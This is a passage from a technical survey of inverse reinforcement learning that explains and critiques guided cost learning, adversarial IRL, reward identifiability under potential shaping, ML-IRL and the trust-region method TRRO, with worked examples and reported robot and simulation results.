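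Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in a fairly general setting, accurate estimation takes about exp(K) samples, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. For trajectories, K adds up over the steps. Over 100 steps, a divergence of 0.05 per step requires about 150 samples, and 0.1 per step requires about 22,000. At five seconds per attempt, 22,000 samples would take about 31 hours of robot motion.

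### Improving the sampler along with the reward

The ideal sampler produces trajectories in proportion to exp(r(τ)), which makes all the weights equal. This distribution depends on the reward, which keeps changing during training, so a fixed sampler cannot match it for long. Guided cost learning therefore improves the sampling policy as it learns the reward. Each iteration has three steps:

1. The robot runs its current policy, and the program adds the new trajectories to those from earlier iterations.
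2. The program updates the reward network using batches of demonstrations and stored trajectories.
3. The policy optimiser uses the new trajectories to take a limited step towards higher reward and entropy.

Guided cost learning updates the policy by only one step before changing the reward again, unlike maximum entropy IRL. Because the stored trajectories come from several policies, the program replaces q with the average density under all of those policies.

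Finn and colleagues tested this procedure on a simulated point mass with 40 demonstrations from known distributions. Dropping the importance weights gave roughly the right average trajectory but too much variation around it. Leaving entropy out of the policy's objective gave no variation. The full method came closest, with a divergence from the true distribution of 273 summed over 100 time steps, or 231 when it used the demonstrations' true densities. The match was still far from exact, since 231 is about 2.3 per step, and a Gaussian with the correct spread but a mean two standard deviations off has a divergence of 2.

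### What the robot learns about its dynamics

"Unknown dynamics" here means that nobody gives the program a transition model in advance. The robot still has to act in the environment, and the policy optimiser fits a model to the results. It uses a method from Levine and Abbeel (2014), in *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics*, which fits a separate linear model for every time step:

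sₜ₊₁ = Aₜsₜ + Bₜaₜ + cₜ + Gaussian noise

A linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method for controlling linear systems, then works backward through these models to find a better controller. The models are accurate only near the trajectories the robot has just produced, so the optimiser limits the divergence between the new controller and the old one. This limit also stops the policy from changing too much in response to a poor early reward.

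A few attempts alone contain too little data to fit such models. In the hardest simulated task, the state has 26 dimensions and the action has 7, so predicting each state variable takes 34 coefficients per time step, but the robot makes only five attempts per iteration. The optimiser therefore fits a rough model to all the transitions observed so far and uses it as a starting point for the local fits. The optimiser does not need an accurate global model, which is hard to learn when contact makes the motion change abruptly.

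The reward update uses only the sampled trajectories and their weights. If the weights depend only on action probabilities, errors in the local models make the sampler less efficient but do not bias the estimate once there are enough samples.

### Regularising the reward

The reward network computes features y from the state and then

r(s,a) = −‖Ay + b‖² − λ‖a‖²

where training adjusts A, b and the network, and λ is a fixed penalty on motor torque. The network initially passes its inputs through unchanged, so the reward starts as a quadratic function of the state. In the simulations it had between 3,000 and 16,000 parameters. A few dozen demonstrations leave most of these undetermined, so Finn and colleagues add two penalties.

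One regulariser penalises changes in the slope of the reward over time. For three successive states, the penalty is the square of (r₃ − r₂) − (r₂ − r₁). This removes rapid fluctuations, which are often a sign of overfitting and make the reward harder to optimise. The other regulariser applies to demonstrations and is meant to make the reward rise at every step, on the assumption that a person doing the task keeps getting closer to the goal. The printed formula is weaker, because it penalises only drops of more than 1 per step.

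In tests on two simulated tasks, each with two kinds of initial sampler, the slope penalty improved performance in all four settings and the progress penalty in three. Without the slope penalty, the robot failed to insert a peg into a hole. The penalties also determine which of many possible rewards the method returns. A smooth reward that rises towards the goal is convenient for training a robot, but the demonstrator's reward may be quite different.

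### Simulated arms

The simulated tasks were moving a point around obstacles, reaching past obstacles with a three-link arm, and inserting a peg into a hole 10 centimetres deep with a seven-joint arm. A policy trained on the true reward supplied the demonstrations, 20 for each arm task and at least 32 for the point task.

Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL and path integral IRL, which also work without a supplied model but do not adapt their samplers. They gave both baselines the same kind of neural reward. The initial samples came either from random motion or from a controller that tracked the average demonstration. Guided cost learning generally did better. Giving the baselines more samples usually did not help, because the added samples came from the same distribution.

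### Plates and almonds

The real robot was a PR2, a research robot with a seven-joint arm that the program controlled through motor torques. People guided the arm by hand through 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task. In one task, the robot had to place a plate gently into a particular slot of a dish rack. A hand-designed reward had produced a fast motion that cracked a plate. In the other task, the robot poured almonds from one cup into another, which it had to locate with a camera. A separate network had already learned to extract visual features from images of the demonstrations.

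The table gives success rates, with the number of sampled attempts in brackets. For pouring, success is the share of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup. The affine reward uses the same formula as the network but with raw inputs instead of learned features.

| Task and reward | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy from training | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the learned reward |
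|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, network | 0% (100) | 100% (90) | 100% |
| Pouring, network | 10% (150 for each of two cup positions) | 84.7% (75 and 130) | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% (150) | 0% (120) | not reported |

Ninety attempts of five seconds each total seven and a half minutes of motion, which is very little for learning to control an arm through its torques. The comparison with relative entropy IRL also supports adapting the sampler, since that method had slightly more attempts and the same kind of network.

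The pouring results are weaker evidence that the method recovered a useful reward. When the robot trained a new policy on the finished reward, only 34% of the almonds landed in the cup. Finn and colleagues explain that on complex tasks the learned reward tends to be accurate only near the trajectories it was trained on. They got better results by running IRL again for each new cup position and using the policy it produced. This works as imitation, but it defeats much of the purpose of learning a reward, which was to use it in new situations.

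### One update per expert observation

Guided cost learning collects a batch of trajectories before updating the reward. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025) wanted to update the reward after every expert observation, for example to infer an opponent's goal during a pursuit. The log of the partition function prevents this because it is estimated as the log of an average over samples, which does not split into one term per sample. They replace the log of the average with the average of the logs, so the objective becomes the demonstrations' average reward minus the samples' average reward.

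They prove that the new loss plus a constant is an upper bound on the original loss if rewards and sampling densities stay within fixed limits. The bound can be loose. For example, if the largest possible weight is e²⁰ times the smallest, the constant is about 18.6.

The new gradient has no importance weights. It is the visit-count gradient with the current policy in place of the soft-optimal one. It therefore avoids the optimism of the 2008 form once the policy has converged, but it has no correction before then.

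Each expert observation leads to one step similar to Newton's method, with a matrix of accumulated second derivatives in place of a fixed learning rate. This matrix has one row and one column for each reward parameter, so the experiments used networks with at most 128 hidden units. For the peg-insertion reward, which has 16,000 parameters, the matrix would have 256 million entries.

In their experiments, Ghanem and colleagues used model predictive path integral control as the sampler, which simulates many possible action sequences at every step and gives more weight to those with high reward. For Half-Cheetah, it simulated 500 sequences of 50 steps at each of 200 time steps, or 5 million steps per episode. By comparison, the PR2 learned to place the plate from 9,000 real steps in total. Ghanem and colleagues' algorithm allows other policy optimisers, but the tested version depends on a fast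 simulator, so the results provide little evidence about robots with unknown dynamics.

They trained each method on the states from a single expert trajectory, without the actions, and repeated the experiment with 12 random seeds. The scores below are averages over all training episodes, with the expert's score set to 1.

| Task | Guided cost learning | Recursive Deep IRL |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.92 | 0.99 |
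| MountainCar | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Half-Cheetah | −0.23 | 0.50 |
| Hopper | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Scores averaged over training favor methods that learn quickly, so these gaps do not show how good the final policies were. The new method also updated its reward 150 to 200 times per episode, compared with 15 for the baselines. When Ghanem and colleagues let guided cost learning update after every observation too, its score rose to 0.10 on Half-Cheetah but fell to 0.84 on CartPole. More frequent updates therefore explain only part of the difference.

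In another test, a target tried to infer the reward of a simulated radar that was chasing it. A radar controlled by the reward that the recursive method inferred earned a true reward of 925, compared with 423 for guided cost learning.

### Samples from an optimal-control solver

*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) reduces the number of samples by choosing them more carefully. Its method, MO-IRL, uses an optimal-control solver to compute the best trajectory for the current reward. Early rewards are poor, so their trajectories contain informative mistakes, such as driving straight through an obstacle. The solver needs a model of the dynamics, and the reward is linear in hand-chosen features, so unlike guided cost learning, MO-IRL neither learns a neural reward nor handles unknown dynamics.

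The method compares the demonstration with the solver's trajectories and proposes a change to the reward weights. It then solves the control problem again and accepts the change only if the new trajectory is closer to the demonstration in features or in cost. Otherwise it cuts the step to a quarter of its size and tries again.

Mehrdad and colleagues emphasise that MO-IRL weights each sample individually, based on the current reward. The weight follows from writing the usual objective in terms of a change to the reward, so it is not an additional correction. MO-IRL also does not divide by a sampling density. In many of the experiments it kept only the latest trajectory, which reduces the partition function to a comparison between the demonstration and the current best alternative and makes the method close to maximum margin planning.

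On a simulated seven-joint Kuka arm with four obstacles and 37 features, MO-IRL used 14 samples and took 22 seconds. The better of two baselines that sample near the demonstration used 55 samples and took 51 seconds. Under the true reward, MO-IRL's trajectory was 14% worse than the optimal one, compared with 18% for that baseline. The same solver had generated the demonstration from the same features, which made the problem easier than learning from a person.

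Two later studies used human data. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modeled reaching movements with a two-joint arm and seven cost terms, such as joint acceleration and torque. The average error in joint angle was 10.4 degrees with fixed weights and 5.6 degrees when the weights could change across eight phases of the movement. The error was about 8 degrees on held-out trials and on a second person's trials.

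Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to 15 people and five starting postures. They fitted one set of time-varying weights to 75 of the 1,500 recorded movements and report an error 27% lower than a baseline with fixed weights for each person. That figure uses an overall error of 11.2 degrees, but their errors for the five postures average 12.5 degrees, which would make the reduction about 20%. The new reward also has many more parameters, with seven weights for every two time steps. Both studies take the arm's mass and inertia from standard body-measurement tables, so errors in those values can change the inferred weights.

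## Adversarial IRL and the transfer of learned rewards

Guided cost learning alternates between improving a reward and improving the policy that produces its samples. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a similar structure. Its generator produces samples, its discriminator estimates the probability that each sample is real, and the two train against each other. Finn and colleagues prove that guided cost learning is equivalent to training a GAN whose discriminator has a particular form. Later researchers built on this result to learn rewards that still work when the environment changes.

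### A classifier with the reward inside it

For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator is

D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ))

where p and q are the probability densities of trajectory τ under the expert and the policy. An ordinary GAN trains a network to output D directly, because the density of a generated image is usually impossible to compute. A robot's program can compute the probabilities of its own actions, so Finn and colleagues insert q as a known quantity. The network only has to supply the expert's density, which takes the maximum entropy form:

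D(τ) = p̂(τ) / (p̂(τ) + q(τ)), with p̂(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z

The discriminator learns the normalizing constant Z along with the reward. Its log-odds are r(τ) − log Z − log q(τ), so it is a standard logistic classifier with the known term −log q(τ) added.

Training the discriminator means maximising the average of log D over demonstrations plus the average of log(1 − D) over the policy's samples. The gradient for the reward weights is

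E_expert[∇r(τ)] − 2 E_mix[D(τ) ∇r(τ)]

where E_mix averages over an equal mixture of demonstrations and samples. Since 2D equals p̂ divided by ½p̂ + ½q, the second term is an importance-weighted average, as in guided cost learning. The best Z makes D average one half over the mixture, and rearranging that condition gives the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function. The policy's reward in this game is log D − log(1 − D), or r(τ) − log q(τ) − log Z. Its expected value is reward plus entropy minus a constant, which is also what guided cost learning's policy optimiser maximises.

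The equivalence holds for a slightly different version of guided cost learning from the one run on the PR2, because the proof uses the current model p̂ as the demonstrator's density instead of a fitted Gaussian.

### GAIL and the vanishing reward

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in 2016. Its discriminator is an unrestricted network that takes a state and an action and does not use the policy's density. The optimal discriminator outputs μ_E / (μ_E + μ_π), where μ_E and μ_π are the visitation frequencies of the expert and the learner. Training the policy to produce state-action pairs that look like the expert's reduces the difference between the two sets of frequencies.

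In the earlier example with two terminal states, the expert picks action a 75% of the time. While the learner picks it 50% of the time, the discriminator's log-odds are ln(0.75/0.5) = 0.41 for a and ln(0.25/0.5) = −0.69 for b. Training on these values makes the learner choose a more often. Once the learner matches the expert, both log-odds are zero, so an agent trained on the finished discriminator would have no reason to prefer either action.

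Saving the discriminator from an earlier stage does not help much, because its output is a ratio of visitation frequencies, which depend on the policy at that stage and on the transition model. Rawat and Rust therefore regard GAIL as unsuitable for predicting behaviour in a changed environment. Fitting a Q-function separately would not recover the reward either. Kang shows that matching the expert's visits constrains only an average of the errors in the Bellman equation, so errors in different states can cancel.

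### From trajectories to single steps

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, which keeps the special discriminator but applies it to single steps because estimates from whole trajectories vary too much.

The derivation starts from the trajectory classifier. Under random transitions, the transition probabilities cancel in the ratio of the two densities, as they do in relative entropy IRL. This leaves

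log [D(τ) / (1 − D(τ))] = Σ [f(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁) − log π(aₜ|sₜ)] − log Z

where f is a learned score for each step. AIRL uses one term of this sum as the log-odds for one step, which gives

D(s,a,s') = exp f(s,a,s') / (exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s))

The program never needs the value of P(s'|s,a), but the learner still has to act in the environment or a simulator.

Kang points out that this discriminator does not follow from the trajectory classifier by probability theory alone. An exact single-step classifier would have to account for every history that could lead to the step. The one-step form is justified because it leads to suitable updates. The policy's reward becomes f − log π, whose expected sum is the total score plus entropy. The discriminator's gradient has the maximum entropy form once the policy is optimal for the current score.

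Each iteration of AIRL has three steps:

1. The learner runs its current policy and records the transitions.
2. The program trains the discriminator to separate these transitions from the expert's.
3. A standard reinforcement learning method updates the policy, with log D − log(1 − D) as the reward.

Ideally, training ends at a saddle point, where neither the discriminator nor the policy can improve. The learner then matches the expert, D is one half everywhere, and f equals log π_E(a|s), the log-probability that the expert takes action a in state s. This is the soft advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how good an action is relative to the value of the state. Unlike GAIL's log-odds, f does not go to zero when the policies match.

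But the advantage transfers poorly as a reward. If r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s), then V = 0 solves the soft Bellman equations under every transition model, and the optimal policy is always π_E. An agent trained on this reward copies the expert's old actions no matter how the environment changes.

For example, suppose a left door leads to a room with a reward of 2 and a right door leads to a room with no reward, and the episode then ends. A soft-optimal expert goes left 88% of the time. The advantage, which is ln 0.88 for going left and ln 0.12 for going right, explains this behavior equally well when used as the reward, with nothing for either room. If the rooms are swapped, an agent with the true reward goes right 88% of the time. An agent with the advantage as its reward still goes left 88% of the time, which now leads to the room with no reward.

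### What behaviour in one environment can reveal

Both rewards in the door example fit because, as Magnac and Thesmar proved for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, behaviour determines a reward only up to potential shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the corresponding result for agents with an entropy bonus. For a fixed P and γ, two rewards r₁ and r₂ have the same soft-optimal policy if and only if some function Φ of the state satisfies

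r₂(s,a) = r₁(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) Φ(s'), summing over next states s'

To prove both directions, first suppose the rewards differ in this way, and set Q₂ = Q₁ + Φ. Adding Φ(s) to every Q-value in state s also adds it to the log-sum-exp, so V₂ = V₁ + Φ. In the soft Bellman equation for r₂, the two terms containing the discounted average of Φ over next states cancel, leaving Q₁ + Φ, so Q₂ is the solution. The policy exp(Q₂ − V₂) equals exp(Q₁ − V₁) because Φ cancels.

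Now suppose both rewards have the same policy π. Since log π = Q − V, each reward satisfies

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

with its own V. Subtracting one equation from the other removes log π and leaves potential shaping with Φ = V₂ − V₁.

The last formula also shows that demonstrations identify the action the expert prefers, but not how much of that preference comes from immediate reward and how much from the value of the states that follow. Cao and colleagues prove that any function of state can serve as V, and that each choice gives exactly one reward consistent with the observed policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions over a fixed horizon, and adds that rewards can also differ in any way at state-action pairs the optimal policy reaches with probability zero.

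Potential shaping is harmful in a new environment only if the reward depends on the old environment's transition probabilities, P. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, where s' is the state that actually follows, preserves the optimal policy under every transition model. A reward that depends only on s and a cannot use the actual next state, so it must include the average of Φ(s') under the old P, which is wrong once P changes. A reward based on the current state alone transfers equally well with γΦ(s') − Φ(s) added, so Fu and colleagues' claim that only current-state rewards can transfer to every environment is too strong.

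### Splitting the score

Fu and colleagues therefore write the score as

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

where g and h are neural networks. They intend g to learn the reward and h to absorb the potential shaping, so that only g has to move to the new environment. If the true reward depends only on the state and the next state is certain, the soft advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), which has the same form. The split succeeds if g = r and h = V, up to constants, is the only solution.

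Kang's version of the proof compares g and h with the correct functions. Let δ = g − r and Δ = h − V. At an exact saddle point, every possible transition satisfies

δ(s) = Δ(s) − γΔ(s')

The left side does not depend on which next state follows, so if one state can lead to two others, Δ must be equal at both. We call two such states linked. If every state can follow some other state and chains of links connect all the states, Δ is the same number c everywhere. Then δ = (1 − γ)c, so g is the true reward plus a constant.

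The proof requires a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, a connected graph of successors and an exact saddle point. In the door example, if g depended on the action, it could equal the expert's log-probabilities, with h set to zero. Excluding actions from g prevents this, but then g cannot represent a true reward that depends on actions. Rawat and Rust note that rewards in economics usually depend on actions, such as whether a person buys a car.

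The condition on the graph can fail in very simple environments. Suppose an agent must move to an adjacent square of a chessboard at every step. It alternates between white and black squares whatever it does, so an extra reward of 1 on every white square does not change its behaviour. The learner therefore cannot tell whether white squares carry this extra reward, which would determine where the agent waits in a new environment that lets it stay put. In the proof, the links connect only squares of the same colour. Objectworld avoids this problem because its agent can stay where it is.

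The requirement of an exact saddle point concerns training rather than the environment. Kang lists the usual GAN problems, such as updates that never converge and policies that cover only part of the expert's behaviour. If training stops away from the saddle point, f reflects the current state of the adversarial game as well as the expert's preferences.

### When the next state is random

When transitions are random, AIRL's score depends on the next state, but its target, log π_E(a|s), does not. In the example with two terminal states, both actions can lead to state 2. The score for that transition would have to be ln 0.75 when the action is a and ln 0.25 when it is b. But the score g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the start and end states.

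If the learner already matches the expert, the discriminator's best compromise is a score of ln 0.75 for reaching state 1 and ln 0.375 for reaching state 2. The difference in reward between the two states is then ln 2 = 0.69, about half the correct 1.37. A policy trained on these scores would choose action a only 64% of the time, so the game does not settle at the expert's policy.

*Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) replaces h(s') with its expected value under a learned transition model. It argues that learning from individual next states takes too much data when transitions are random and there are many states. In the example, action a reaches state 1 with probability 0.8 and action b never does, so their scores now differ by 0.8 times the difference in h between the states. Setting the score difference equal to ln 3 gives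 the correct reward gap of 1.37. However, the method needs the transition model that AIRL was designed to avoid, and errors in that model affect the reward.

The 2024 paper proves that its shaped reward has the same optimal policy as the original. This holds for potential shaping in general, so the proof does not show that the method finds the true reward. Kang explains that even with a perfect transition model, finding the true reward also requires that constants be the only state functions whose expected next value is the same for every action.

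A choice between a safe option and a gamble violates this condition. Suppose one action always leads to state 2, while the other leads to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability. Raising the reward of state 1 by 1 and lowering that of state 3 by 1 leaves the value of the gamble unchanged. The expert's preference between states 1 and 3 therefore cannot be inferred from its choices, which matters if a new environment offers a direct choice between them.

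*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lets the reward depend on actions and ties the potential to empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. Fixing the potential selects a single reward, but by the theorem of Cao and colleagues, fixing any other potential would also select one, and the demonstrations provide no evidence for choosing empowerment. The selected reward matches the true one only if the expert's values happen to follow the same pattern as empowerment.

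### A changed maze and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random decision problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where only actions taken in state 0 earned a reward. AIRL recovered the true reward when it used a state-only reward, but a shaped advantage when it used a state-action reward. After they replaced the transition matrix, the state-only reward still led to optimal behaviour, while the state-action reward did only slightly better than random choice.

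The state-only version did well here even though randomly drawn transition matrices normally make the next state uncertain. Kang's further condition helps to explain why. Each state's four actions give three equations that a leftover potential would have to satisfy, so the 16 states give 48 equations in 16 unknowns. With random matrices, only a constant potential satisfies them all. The compromise in the discriminator could still bias the result, but the bias was apparently small.

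The larger tests used simulated bodies with continuous movement. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze where the way around a wall was on the left during training and on the right during testing. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. For AIRL and the trajectory version of the GAN, the researchers used the learned reward to train a new policy in the changed environment. GAIL has no reward to transfer, so they ran its old policy there without retraining.

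Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal in the changed maze. The other learned rewards favored the old route, which was now blocked. GAIL's policy scored −29.9, and the trajectory version scored −40.2 with a state-action reward and −41.8 with a state-only one.

On the disabled ant, agents trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3 on average over five runs. The ant turned to face forward and crawled with its hind legs. GAIL's policy scored −58.8 and the two trajectory versions scored −44.8 and −43.4, and none of them moved the ant forward. An agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5, more than twice AIRL's score. Fu and colleagues describe the behaviour from their transferred rewards as optimal or near-optimal, which overstates the result for the ant.

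They also compared the methods on ordinary imitation, without any change to the environment. Each method received 50 demonstrations.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory version | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
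| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

The trajectory version failed on everything except the pendulum, which supports the move to single steps. AIRL with a state-action reward did about as well as GAIL. Restricting the reward to states made little difference on Swimmer but halved the score on Half-Cheetah. One likely reason is that such running tasks usually penalise motor effort, which depends on the action. A user who needs the reward to transfer may therefore have to accept worse imitation in the original environment.

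### How much the adversarial game adds

Kang's main criticism is that a perfect saddle point gives only the log-probabilities of the expert's actions, which a classifier can learn directly from the recorded states and actions, without adversarial training or further interaction with the environment. The reward then comes from the extra assumptions, and he prefers to assume a known reward for one action in each state. He co-developed a rival method that relies on this assumption, so he is not a neutral critic. His mathematics is sound, but the reward assumed to be known can be wrong, just as the state-only assumption can.

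The criticism also applies to a learner with unlimited data. With a few dozen demonstrations, a policy that only copies recorded actions makes small mistakes that lead it to states the expert never visited, where it makes larger ones. Finn and colleagues give this as a reason for adversarial training even when direct maximum likelihood is possible. The discriminator is trained on the states the learner visits, so it can penalise unfamiliar states that a copying method never encounters in training.

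Cao and colleagues also object that the trajectory formula behind these methods assumes a myopic expert, who judges each action only by its immediate score, and Kang repeats the objection. This is a fair description of AIRL's final score, since choosing actions in proportion to exp f reproduces the expert without any planning. But it is misleading as a criticism of the trajectory formula when transitions are deterministic, because an expert who plans all the way to the destination produces exactly the route probabilities in the taxi study.

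Rawat and Rust are more favourable to adversarial methods. They cite Kaji and colleagues (2023), who studied estimators that adjust a model until a classifier cannot tell its simulated data from real data. With enough data and a correct model, such an estimator is as precise as the best conventional one, because the classifier finds the most informative differences by itself. This supports using a classifier to fit behaviour, but it does not help to choose between rewards that produce identical behaviour.

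Rawat and Rust also describe how Lee and colleagues (2026) used AIRL to study readers of serialised fiction. The state includes the text of the chapter, and at each point the reader either continues or leaves. Lee and colleagues assign zero to both the reward for leaving and the value of the state that follows. The score for leaving is then −h(s), so the probability that a reader leaves determines h, and the reward for reading follows from it. This allows the reward to depend on the action. But readers do not know what the next chapter contains, and AIRL handles this uncertainty only approximately.

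The fitted model predicts that free access helps readers who are willing to pay get through weaker episodes and can increase their later purchases. It also predicts that the publisher would earn more revenue by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free. The publisher has yet to try these prices, whereas Fu and colleagues could run their ant and measure the result. Rawat and Rust's survey of August 2026 still cites the 2017 ant experiment as evidence that AIRL's rewards transfer when the dynamics change.

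## Single-loop maximum likelihood IRL

AIRL alternates small updates to its policy and its discriminator, without fully optimizing the policy for any one reward and with no guarantee of convergence. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) introduces ML-IRL, which keeps the alternation but drops the discriminator. ML-IRL updates the reward directly with the visit-count gradient of the likelihood and has a proven convergence rate.

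### One policy update per reward update

Each round of ML-IRL has four steps:

1. The program computes the soft Q-function of the current policy under the current reward. This is the reward and entropy the learner would collect by taking action a in state s and then following its current policy forever.
2. It forms a new policy that picks each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a).
3. It picks one expert trajectory and runs the new policy once in the environment.
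4. It adds up γᵗ∇r(sₜ,aₜ) along both trajectories, subtracts the learner's total from the expert's, and moves the reward weights by α times the difference.

Steps 1 and 2 make up one round of soft policy iteration. Repeating them with a fixed reward would lead to the soft-optimal policy. ML-IRL performs them only once before each reward update, so the learner's term in the gradient comes from a policy that is slightly out of date.

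Unlike guided cost learning, ML-IRL needs no importance weights. Its soft Q-function averages the values of the possible next states, so it fits the causal form and avoids the 2008 formula's tendency to overvalue actions that have a chance of a lucky outcome.

Despite the name "single loop", step 1 requires computing the exact soft Q-function of a policy, which takes as much work as a Newton step in Rust's inner loop. This is impossible in large problems, so the practical version runs a few updates of soft actor-critic instead.

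### Why the policy can keep up with the reward

An inner loop that always stops halfway can settle on a reward gap twice the correct size, as in the earlier example with two terminal states. ML-IRL avoids this because each round starts from the previous policy, so the remaining error keeps shrinking whenever the reward stands still. Let eₖ be the largest difference, in round k, between the soft Q-values of the current policy and those of the soft-optimal policy. Zeng and colleagues show that

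eₖ ≤ γeₖ₋₁ + 2L‖θₖ − θₖ₋₁‖

where L limits how much the optimal soft Q-values can change when the reward weights move by one unit. The first term is the old error, which one round of soft policy iteration multiplies by at most γ. The other term is the new error from moving the reward.

Suppose each reward update changes the optimal soft Q-values by at most 0.001. With γ = 0.9, the error in the estimated Q-values settles at or below 0.002/(1 − 0.9) = 0.02. The log-probabilities of actions are off by at most twice that, so each probability is within about 4% of its correct value. With γ = 0.99 and the same change per update, the error bound rises to 0.2, and a probability could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5.

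Smaller reward steps therefore let the policy follow the reward more closely, but the reward also changes more slowly. For a run of K rounds, the theorem uses a constant step size proportional to 1/K^σ, with σ between 0 and 1. The best balance is σ = 1/2, so a run 100 times as long uses steps one tenth the size. The average error in the log-probabilities and the average squared length of the gradient then both fall in proportion to 1/√K, so halving the length of the gradient takes about 16 times as many rounds.

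A small gradient means only that the reward is near a stationary point. For a linear reward, that point is the global maximum, but for a neural network it may not be.

The proof also depends on assumptions that deep IRL often violates. One is the same condition on long-run visits that the theorem about very wide networks requires. The gradient of the reward with respect to its weights must also be bounded in length and change smoothly as the weights change. A network of rectified linear units fails the smoothness condition because its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off.

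The theorem also assumes exact soft Q-values in step 1, which Zhang and colleagues call a key limitation. In one of their alternatives, the number of soft Q-learning steps grows by one with every reward update, so K updates take about K²/2 steps. They developed their single-loop algorithm to avoid that extra work.

### Locomotion and the disabled ant

Zeng and colleagues tested ML-IRL on five locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with a single expert trajectory for each. On the Ant task, it scored 4,984 with a state-action reward and 4,675 with a state-only reward, compared with 5,926 for the expert. Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, scored 760.

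The margin over f-IRL, the strongest baseline, was much smaller. f-IRL learns a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state. It scored 4,572 on Ant and beat one of the two versions of ML-IRL on three of the five tasks. f-IRL also ran in a single loop, though without a convergence proof, so these results support alternating updates more than ML-IRL in particular.

The researchers also repeated Fu and colleagues' test of transferring a reward to an ant with disabled front legs. An agent trained on ML-IRL's state-only reward scored 188, compared with 156 for f-IRL and 320 for the true reward. The score they list for AIRL, 130.3, is identical to the one published in 2017, so they probably copied it instead of rerunning the method.

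### A trust region for the reward

An algorithm that converges over a long run can still make the reward worse in individual updates. Chen and colleagues designed Trust Region Reward Optimization (TRRO) so that no update lowers the likelihood. They adapted the idea from Trust Region Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each policy change small enough that a simple approximation of the objective stays reliable.

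Computing the true likelihood of a candidate reward requires new planning. TRRO's surrogate likelihood keeps the old policy instead:

surrogate(θ) = E_expert[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ] − (reward plus entropy that the old policy collects under r)

At the old reward, the surrogate and the true likelihood have the same value and the same gradient. At any other reward, the surrogate is at least as high as the likelihood, because the old policy does no better than the best policy for that reward.

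The earlier example shows why the surrogate needs a limit. Both rewards start at zero, and only r₁ changes. The expert receives 0.6r₁ and the old policy receives 0.4r₁ plus its entropy, so the surrogate is 0.2r₁ − log 2, which grows without bound as r₁ increases. The true likelihood peaks at r₁ = 1.37 and falls below its starting value at about r₁ = 3.05.

TRRO therefore subtracts a penalty. Let ε be the largest change in reward for any state-action pair. Chen and colleagues prove that

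L(θ) ≥ surrogate(θ) − Cε

for a constant C that depends on the number of actions, the discount factor and the size of the rewards. At the old reward ε is zero and the two sides are equal. Any new reward that raises the right side must therefore raise the likelihood by at least as much. Choosing the reward with the highest right side, finding its optimal policy and repeating gives a likelihood that never falls.

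This guarantee assumes an exact soft-optimal policy after every reward update, which requires the full inner loop again. A more serious problem is that C is very large. For CartPole with γ = 0.9, the formula gives C ≈ 111,374. Changing the rewards by at most ε changes the discounted rewards of the expert and the old policy by at most ε/(1 − γ) each, so the surrogate can gain at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε. The penalty is over 5,000 times larger than this maximum gain.

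C exceeds 2/(1 − γ) in every problem, so the right side is always highest at the old reward. An exact implementation of TRRO therefore never changes the reward, which is the only reason the likelihood never falls. Chen and colleagues mention in a footnote that the bound may have a local maximum at the old reward, but not that this is always the global maximum.

A penalty proportional to ε² would fix this. The surrogate exceeds the likelihood by the soft value lost by keeping the old policy under the new reward. This loss equals the discounted sum of the old policy's divergence from the new optimal policy. A reward change of ε changes the optimal soft Q-values by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the divergence in each state is at most ε²/(2(1 − γ)²). Summing over time gives a penalty of ε²/(2(1 − γ)³), or 500ε² at γ = 0.9. If the gradient is not zero, a small enough change can raise the surrogate by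 more than this penalty, so an exact step would increase the likelihood.

### What PIRO runs

Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO) is the practical version of TRRO, and it differs from the theorem in several ways:

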